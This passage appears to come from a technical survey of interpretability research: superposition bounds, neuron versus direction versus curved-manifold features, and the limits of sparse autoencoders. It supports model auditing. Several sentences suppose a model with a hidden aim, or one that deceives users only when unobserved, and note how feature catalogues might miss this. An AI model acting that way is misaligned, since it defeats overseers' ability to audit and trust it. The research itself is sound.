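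Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, analysed a task that is easier to treat mathematically. Given $n$ features that are each on or off, the network must make it possible to read the logical AND of every pair, meaning whether both features are on. One such pair is "the text is about a landmark" and "the text is about France". A single neuron can compute one AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, but using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

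Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair estimates the AND of that pair. Other active features change the output of some of those neurons, but if few features are on, the average stays close to the correct value.

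If every input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons required grows more slowly than any power of $n$. If the inputs are in superposition, a single layer needs roughly $\sqrt n$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Small errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them, which raises the required width to about $n^{2/3}$. A network of width $d$ can therefore imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 262,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

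These are upper bounds on the neurons required, since they show that a certain number is enough. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also proves a lower bound. In its version of the task, the network must compute a specified list of $p$ ANDs and leave the results in superposition for the next layer. This takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{p \log p}$ neurons, and the paper gives a construction that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log p}$ of that limit.

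The lower bound follows from a counting argument. The network needs different weights for each list of $p$ pairs, and there are so many possible lists that the weights must contain at least on the order of $p \log p$ bits. A layer of width $d$ has about $d^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $d^2$ must be at least on the order of $p \log p$. The argument holds for any activation function and any way of connecting the neurons, even if the network gets some fraction of the inputs wrong.

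A layer of width $d$ can therefore compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ features of this kind. For $d = 4{,}096$, that suggests one or two million, although the unknown constant could change the figure considerably. This limit does not apply to storage alone, since the number of features a layer can store may be exponential in $d$. This is good news for an auditor, because a model may compute with far fewer features than the number of directions it has room for.

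Hänni and colleagues' single layer provides all 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 features with far fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's lower bound requires. The two results are consistent because Hänni and colleagues' network never has to select particular pairs. The weights that read out the answers select them, and Hänni and colleagues' count leaves those weights out. A later layer that used specific ANDs would have to contain them.

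Li and colleagues have since calculated the constants for reading every pairwise AND from random directions. They count only the width of the stored vector and allow a separate output unit for each AND. When $k$ is tiny compared with $n$, the required width is between 2 and 16 times $k \log n$, depending on the units' thresholds and the criterion for success. Making the expected number of errors vanish takes more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability, because errors cluster. If one feature's readout is unusually far off, it can cause errors in every AND that includes that feature. In one extreme simulation, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, although the expected number of errors was $2.8 \times 10^{19}$.

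For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the formulas allow roughly 15 to 24 features to be active at once, compared with about 60 when the units only have to read single features. If the network must be correct for every combination of active features, the required width again grows as $k^2 \log n$.

### From the proofs to real models

The Welch bound and the recovery theorems are proved for any network that meets their assumptions, mainly that each feature has a fixed direction, that an activation is the sum of the directions of its active features, and that few features are active at once. The claim that large language models meet these assumptions is a conjecture. Adler and Shavit's lower bound assumes less about the network, but it concerns logical tasks with outputs in a specified order, and the size of the network they construct grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.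 Li and colleagues leave open what happens when the directions are learned in training rather than chosen at random.

Elhage and colleagues showed experimentally that training can produce superposition in small networks. They regard the polysemantic neurons of larger models as consistent with superposition, and expect it to carry over to those models more reliably than the triangles and pentagons found in the small ones. But polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because they have other possible causes. A network with fewer features than dimensions could store them in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Its neurons would then look polysemantic, even though a rotation would be enough to separate the features. In 2026 some researchers also argued that the neurons called polysemantic had been misread.

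There is some evidence that networks compute in the ways these constructions suggest. Adler and Shavit cite later work in which small networks developed one of the techniques from their construction through ordinary training. Hänni and colleagues point to experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to an activation barely affected the output. Error correction would have that effect, but they call this evidence weak.

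Hänni and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. If hundreds of features are active on a typical token, a 4,096-dimensional stream could not keep a million features separate with a single threshold for each. The network would have to represent fewer features, accept more errors or store some features in another form.

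## Whether features are neurons, directions or curved regions

Before researchers can break a network's activations into parts, they have to decide what counts as one part. Researchers chose the features of the toy models of superposition in advance. In a language model they have to find the features, and they have looked for them in single neurons, in directions that combine many neurons or coordinates, and in circles and other curves that span several dimensions.

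Whether features are neurons, directions or curved regions determines how much work an auditor has to do. Anyone with white-box access can list a network's neurons. Directions are harder to list because the auditor has to estimate them from data. An auditor who isn't expecting a curve may mistake it for dozens of separate directions.

### The case for reading neurons directly

An engineer can rotate the residual stream without changing any output, but rotating an MLP's neurons would change what the MLP computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. A network therefore has one natural set of neurons, apart from their order and, in some designs, their scale. If each neuron had a clear meaning, researchers could interpret the network directly from its neurons.

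Many researchers stopped treating individual neurons as features around 2020, partly because of two examples from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In one, a single neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In the other, from the Circuits programme's paper *Zoom In* (2020), a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Superposition offered a possible explanation, which is that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features together. Early results on language models were also discouraging. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the median neuron of a small model scored zero on a 14-point interpretability scale. An OpenAI project that year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

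*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project, and now works at Goodfire. He thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. If the network had stored a car feature among its dog neurons, later neurons would need to extract it, and Cammarata found none that do. He knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

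He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret in the retrained version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the arbitrary mixtures one would expect from superposition. This is good evidence that superposition was not what made InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to keep track of far more than the contents of a picture.

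For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. His figures count neuron "poles", a term that makes sense only for the kind of MLP many recent models use, called SwiGLU. Each neuron there multiplies two readings of the residual-stream vector $h$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first factor works as a gate. It stays close to zero when $g_i \cdot h$ is negative and grows when it is positive. The second factor can have either sign. If $g_i \cdot h = 3$ and $u_i \cdot h = 2$, the activation is about 5.7, and if $u_i \cdot h = -2$, it is about −5.7. A neuron can respond to one thing with positive values and to another with negative ones, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. (Which pole is positive is arbitrary, since an engineer could flip the signs of $u_i$ and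 the neuron's output vector together.)

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

The 90% figure depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations a researcher includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. It will seem to have one job if the researcher looks only at its strongest activations, but may seem to have several if the weak ones are included. Cammarata makes this point himself and treats the number as a rough guide. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of strong activations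 aren't arbitrary mixtures.

He attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to others during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history explains how the phrase is connected to the letters.

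This explanation is too easy to apply. A patient researcher can connect almost any two things through a series of reasonable steps, even if training didn't follow those steps. One check is to watch neurons develop during training, as Cammarata did. Another is to write a description of a neuron and test whether it predicts what the neuron does on new text.

### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published such tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They asked whether a neuron's important activations are rare, whether a short description can cover them, and whether that description predicts when the neuron will fire.

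They first set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, which raised its loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the token that comes next. If the original loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would mean that the model typically gave the right token about 6% less probability, a modest drop given how many activations were removed. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

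Tigges and colleagues then examined what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. When two texts activate a neuron for the same computational reason, they count that as one role, even if the texts seem unrelated.

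Research agents, AI systems that run experiments on their own, then wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire anywhere in a passage, and distinguished passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because a description can be too broad and still score well. For example, if a neuron responds only to French landmarks but its description is "anything French", the description would score well because few random passages mention France. Testing it on passages about French cooking would expose the error.

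In the stricter simulation test, a model reads a neuron's description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers remove the real neuron, which damages the network's predictions, and measure how much of the damage the simulated activations repair. When the neuron was strongly active, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore contain much of what the rest of the network uses, but the test covers only one neuron at a time. Errors might build up if someone replaced thousands of neurons with simulations.

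A third model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that makes this possible identifies something the neuron responds to, but it may omit a weaker or rarer use.

A neuron's rare uses could matter most in an audit. One neuron in the paper is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. If a model had a hidden aim that affected its behaviour only in unusual situations, the neurons involved might look just as ordinary, because a rarely active mode contributes little to an average. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

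### How many neurons a model needs at once

The sparsity result came from a single model. Later in November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use their whole MLPs for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, the study measured how many of the strongest neuron activations it had to keep on each token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

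Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other dense families showed the same pattern, less steeply:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
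|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of this increase may come from the way the study set its limit. Larger models usually have lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% allows their loss to rise by less. A loss of 3.0 may rise by 0.087, while a loss of 2.0 may rise by only 0.058. This seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold increase.

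inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's own figure. The model that Goodfire tested sends each token through a few chosen experts and through one shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, which is 7.8%, and left the shared expert alone. Counting the shared expert's neurons as well, they had kept about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. That is still sparse, but less so than the headline number suggests.

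Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are because of the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses which experts process each token. If the router sends an expert mostly text about geography, the expert's neurons will appear to specialise in geography, even if they would respond to other things. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, an algorithm for grouping similar vectors, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did under the router. No one has run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

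None of this contradicts the claim that each neuron has one main job. A network could have a million neurons with one clear job each and use 286,000 of them to choose a single word. In the reply's title, "clean" means that few neurons are active at once, whereas Cammarata mostly uses it to mean that a neuron's activations belong together. inneratom-ai has announced a study of labels to test the 90% figure directly. The large count makes it hard to read a whole computation, but Transluce's work on neuron circuits suggests that explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons.

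Other researchers doubt how much even correct labels would achieve. *Media Monitor* relays three objections that MIT Technology Review collected in October:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and one that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.
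- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but not a significant change to the overall outlook for interpretability.

The November paper partly answers Potts by backing up an informal essay with measurements. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are estimates of different things, so they don't conflict. Someone can know that one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and another to steam engines without knowing how the model decides whether to answer a question about shipwrecks. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that he doesn't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

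Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, picks out two results from the essay besides the audit: layers that Cammarata reduced to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons the network already had. If that holds widely, much of the search for hidden features inside MLPs has been unnecessary.

Even if each neuron stood for a separate feature, the features would be in superposition once they reached the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each writes its own fixed vector into a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap. Single-feature neurons would make the MLPs easier to interpret, but attention heads read from the stream and have no neurons of this kind, so a researcher needs some other unit to describe what they receive.

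### Features as directions

The usual choice is a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature by adding a fixed vector to its activations, and adds more of it when the feature is stronger. An activation is then a weighted sum:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a constant. A neuron is a special case, in which the direction lines up with one axis of the MLP's hidden layer.

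There is good reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. An attention head or an MLP first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, so everything it reads is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. If "the text is about France" has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, whereas a more complicated code would take extra layers to decode.

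Some of the evidence that features are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the word vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and found that the closest word to the result was "queen". This suggests that one direction stands for gender and another for royalty. The example is a little less tidy than it sounds, because the search leaves out the three words used in the sum, and "king" would otherwise often come first.

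Experiments that change activations give stronger evidence. For example, changing activations along the refusal direction mentioned earlier steers a model's behaviour, which would hardly be possible if the direction were a by-product that the model doesn't use.

Researchers can easily miss a direction, as happened with a model that plays the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes did badly at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but more complicated probes did well, which suggested that the model used a non-linear code. A year later, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg used linear probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes worked well, and moving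 an activation along the directions the researchers had found changed which moves the model treated as legal.

The reason is simple once one writes out the cases. A piece is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn:

| Player to move | The piece is mine | The piece is theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | White |
| White | White | Black |

If the model represents ownership and whose turn it is with one direction each, no weighted sum of the two can give the colour, because the colour that ownership implies reverses every turn. The model already had these directions, but the researchers had looked for colour instead of ownership.

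This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. When a linear probe fails, a defender can always reply that the network represents a different feature that nobody has thought of yet. Sometimes, as with Othello, the defender is right. The hypothesis has a weak version, that networks represent many features as directions, and a strong version, that they represent all features this way. The examples support the weak version well but can't establish the strong one, because however many features are found to be directions, others may not be.

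### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found features that a single direction can't represent. Any two ordinary features, such as a text's language and its politeness, span a plane, but it would be odd to call that plane one two-dimensional feature. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together.

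The days of the week are a good example. An idealised version places them at equal distances around a circle, so that day $k$, counting Monday as zero, has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
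| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A researcher who had only the first coordinate might label it "close to Monday". The label would be accurate, but the coordinate would not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The two coordinates also depend on each other, because if the first is 1, the second has to be 0. The choice of axes is arbitrary too, since rotating them gives two new coordinates that describe the circle equally well.

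A circle is useful for arithmetic that wraps around. To move two days forward, a network can rotate the point representing the day by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Saturday to Monday. If the days lay on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the network would need a separate rule for returning to the start after Sunday.

To find such shapes, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then examined how activations were distributed within each group's space. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order. To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as what day comes two days after Monday. When they moved an activation to another day's place on the circle, the model's answer shifted accordingly. The circle was therefore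 part of how these models solved at least this type of problem.

Ordinary linear probes wouldn't have revealed any of this. In the table, Monday is the only day whose first coordinate exceeds 0.8, so a probe with that threshold would detect Monday perfectly. A probe pointing at each of the other six days would work just as well. A researcher could conclude that the model has seven separate features, each with its own direction, and never notice that the days have an order or that the model can step from one to the next.

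### One curve, many entries

A dictionary of single directions divides up a curve in a similar way. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, as the time of day might, and a dictionary may use only one entry at a time. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the hardest points to describe lie halfway between two entries, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The dictionary can scale the nearest entry up or down, but it still leaves a squared error of

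$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\right)$$

With 7 entries, the worst error is about 19% of the activation's squared length. With 12 it is about 7%, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 100. A researcher would then have 100 features, each with a sensible label and each active for about a quarter of an hour of the day, even though two numbers are enough to specify any point on the circle exactly.

Letting two entries be active at once removes the error, but many different dictionaries then fit equally well. Any point on the circle between two neighbouring directions is a weighted sum of them, so a dictionary of three directions, set 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct the entire circle exactly. Dictionaries of 4, 7 or 50 directions can too, so none of these sets of features is more correct than the others. The number of features a researcher finds depends on the size of the dictionary and how strongly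 its training favours using one entry over two.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes features that lie on curved manifolds in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The paper examines how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Tokens vary in length and the model has no view of the page, so it has to count the characters on the current line, calculate the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

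A dictionary of sparse features represented the count as a family of separate features. One was active near the start of a line, another a little further along, and later ones covered wider ranges. Place cells in the brain behave similarly, each firing when an animal is in a particular location. But when the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed one continuous curve. Six dimensions of the residual stream captured about 95% of the curve's variation.

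When a network bends a number line into a winding curve through six dimensions, the curve is a compromise between two simpler layouts. A straight line would need only one dimension, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line was very long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them cleanly but would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable using only six, though some distant stretches of it end up closer together than they would on a straight line.

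The shape also explains how the model uses the count. Certain attention heads compare the current position on the line with the line width. Both quantities lie on curves, and such a head in effect rotates one curve against the other so that they line up best when the count is a certain distance short of the width. On a simple circle, if position $i$ has angle $\theta_i$ and width $k$ has angle $\theta_k$, a head that rotates the position by $\delta$ produces the score

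$$\cos(\theta_i + \delta - \theta_k)$$

This is highest when the position is less than the width by exactly $\delta$. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the space remaining, which the model then combines with the length of the next word. If 8 characters remain and the next word needs 9, the model should predict a line break.

Someone could also describe all this by listing how strongly each separate entry for the count interacts with each entry for the width. That list might be accurate, but it would replace one rotation with a long table of connections. Reading neurons could lead to the same problem. Suppose ten neurons each respond to a different stretch of the line. Each would count as clean, because a short description predicts when it fires, but the ten descriptions would not show that the model is counting.

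Directions still matter in both examples, because the circle of days lies in a flat plane, the counting curve lies in a flat six-dimensional space, and the model reads both with ordinary matrices. But the examples contradict the assumption that each feature has a single direction of its own. Nobody yet knows how common curved features are. Days, months and character counts all have an obvious order, so researchers know where to look and can recognise a circle. If a model's estimates of how closely it is being supervised lay along a curve, nobody would know in advance what shape to expect.

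### Whether a complete list of features is possible

Elhage and colleagues proposed listing all of a network's features and then checking the list for anything dangerous. Even if researchers could find neurons, directions and curves equally well, this plan would still rely on what its critics call the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis combines two claims, that a network's whole computation consists of features with their own directions, and that each feature stands for something a person could recognise. These claims are separate, because a network could use directions for everything and still have many that correspond to no human concept.

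One objection is that concepts have no fixed level of detail. A model that handles 10 languages and 100 topics might represent them with 110 directions and combine them as needed. A larger dictionary could instead learn 1,000 entries, one for each pairing, such as "cooking, in French". Each entry would just combine two existing features, but researchers could mistake the entries for hundreds of new ones. In the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every passage in its training data could reconstruct all of them without explaining anything.

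Some parts of a computation may also mean nothing on their own. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a transformer has variables like that, a researcher who collects the texts that activate them will see no pattern, even if the variables are clean. The researcher would have to study the surrounding computation to learn what they are for. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they classify neurons by their connections rather than by the texts that activate them.

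The most serious objection is that a system can behave consistently without representing that behaviour anywhere. In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a programmer who says that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description may be useful to anyone playing against the program, but the code contains no rule about bringing the queen out early. The tendency comes from many other rules working together.

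A language model could mislead people in the same way. Training might leave it with many small habits, such as leaving out awkward facts or agreeing too readily, that together deceive its users, although nothing inside it stands for "deceive the user". If a model misleads people only when nobody is checking, though, its activations must differ between the two situations, and a researcher might be able to find that difference. The model must also select each misleading answer over an honest one at some point in its computation. But finding where that selection happens doesn't explain why it happens, just as finding the variable that holds a chess program's next move doesn't explain the move.

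An auditor can show that a model represents something worrying by finding a single feature, and the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis gives good reason to look. Concluding that a model is safe because no such feature appears on the list would require the strong feature hypothesis to be true. Even a perfect catalogue of neurons, directions and curves could leave out a tendency that the model never explicitly represents, like the tendency of Dennett's chess program to bring its queen out early.

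## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: what they recover and what they miss

Researchers who want a list of a model's features usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. They have no correct list to train it towards, so they train it to reconstruct each activation accurately from a small number of active entries, because they can measure both accuracy and sparsity. Most of the known failures occur because an SAE can do well on both measures without finding the model's features.

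### How an SAE and a transcoder work

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ belongs to one dictionary entry, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that entry's direction. The SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters have between about 16,000 and a million entries. In the original design, training minimises the average of

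$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the numbers in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count.

The penalty is the sum of the entries' sizes. The number of active entries would be a more natural choice, but it stays the same when an entry's value changes slightly, so it gives the training procedure no direction in which to improve. Using the sum creates a loophole, because halving every number in $z$ and doubling every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers close this loophole by fixing the length of each column at 1.

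A small example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose an activation contains three perpendicular features, "landmark" with strength 1, "France" with strength 0.5 and "formal writing" with strength 0.1, and the SAE has already learned their directions. For a feature of strength $a$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The loss is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at $z = 0$ if that value is negative.

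| $\lambda$ | Landmark, France, formal writing | Active entries | Squared error | Share of the activation's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.95, 0.45, 0.05 | 3 | 0.0075 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 1.2 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 49% |

A larger sparsity penalty leaves fewer active features and makes the reconstruction less accurate. The weakest feature disappears first, even if it matters a lot to the model's behaviour. The penalty also shrinks the activations of the remaining features, so "landmark" ends up at 0.4 instead of 1.

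Newer designs mostly avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values. With $k = 1$, it would keep "landmark" at full strength, and the error would be 21% of the squared length instead of 49%. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so complicated ones can use more entries than simple ones. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry and leaves any value above it unchanged.

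A transcoder has the same two steps but a different target. It reads the input to an MLP, $h'$, and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h' + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network, while a transcoder describes a step of the computation. A transcoder entry might respond to the Eiffel Tower and write a vector that raises the logit for "Paris". Researchers build many circuit graphs by putting the transcoder in the MLP's place and tracing connections between entries. But the transcoder may compute the right output differently from the MLP, so a close match on outputs does not guarantee that it is faithful to the network's own computation.

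The entries that sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn come without labels. To label one, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the entry is most active, and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. They then test the label with another language model. In one common test, called detection, this model uses the label to predict which new passages activate the entry. In another, called fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the entry is active on those tokens.

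Labels can be wrong even when the entry is informative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an entry that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The entry's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.989, where guessing would give 0.5.

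### The part that no entry explains

An auditor can calculate the reconstruction error, $h - \hat{h}$, for any token. This measures how much the SAE missed, but not what the missing part means. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao found that as dictionaries grew, the error fell toward a floor above zero.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what SAE error consists of. Using about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the researchers fitted the best linear map from the activation to the SAE's error vector. If an SAE has no entry for French landmarks, for example, the direction that represents them will appear in the error whenever the text mentions one, and a linear map should be able to predict it. Any error that a linear map can't predict would need another explanation.

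The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70–95% of its variance in most of the SAEs. Large and small SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens.

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size if the number of active entries didn't change. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and had entries that were harder to interpret, so that part probably contains fewer ordinary features that lack a dictionary entry. Leaving it out still raised the language model's loss in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

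Choosing the SAE's active entries by a slower, more careful search barely reduced the error. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more, which suggests that some of it comes from the SAE's own limitations rather than from anything unreadable in the model. Curved features and components active on nearly every token are other possible causes. The projection that this error will persist in much larger SAEs is an extrapolation, though from a trend spanning several orders of magnitude in dictionary size.

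### Entries with exceptions

Even an SAE with perfect reconstruction can mislead. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $t$, both of length 1. Every time the word is "short", both features are present and the activation is $s + t$. Two dictionaries can reproduce it exactly:

| Dictionary | Entries active on "short" | Sum of sizes |
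|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $t$ | Both, at 1 each | 2 |
| $s$ and $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ | Only the second, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

On any other word that starts with S, the two dictionaries do equally well. Training therefore pushes toward the second, in which the "starts with S" entry is switched off for "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this absorption, because the entry for "short" has absorbed part of the general "starts with S" feature.

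They first reproduced it with artificial data. Four features had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rare features appear only together with the common one. The SAE's entry for the common feature stayed off whenever that rare feature was present, and the entry for the rare feature pointed along the sum of the two directions.

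The same thing happens in language models. An SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, counting from layer 0, has an entry that seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many such words it catches with how often its detections are right, is 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. An entry for "short" activates instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the first entry's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount.

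To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off individual entries. Switching off the "short" entry reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. When they removed the "starts with S" part from that entry before switching the entry off, doing so no longer had a significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, with more in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active entries. Its measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only clear cases in which one absorbing entry dominates and doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. The paper studied spelling because anyone can check which words start with S, but nobody has a similar list for deception. An entry that activates on many kinds of deception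 could have an exception for one of them, and the passages where it is most active, which researchers use to write its label, would not reveal the exception.

Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. A feature that has one entry in a small SAE may have several in a larger one, such as separate entries for a capital L and a small l at the start of a word. An auditor who finds both can combine them. With absorption, the missing cases may be spread over many entries for individual words, where the auditor has no reason to look.

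### Dictionaries that depend on size and seed

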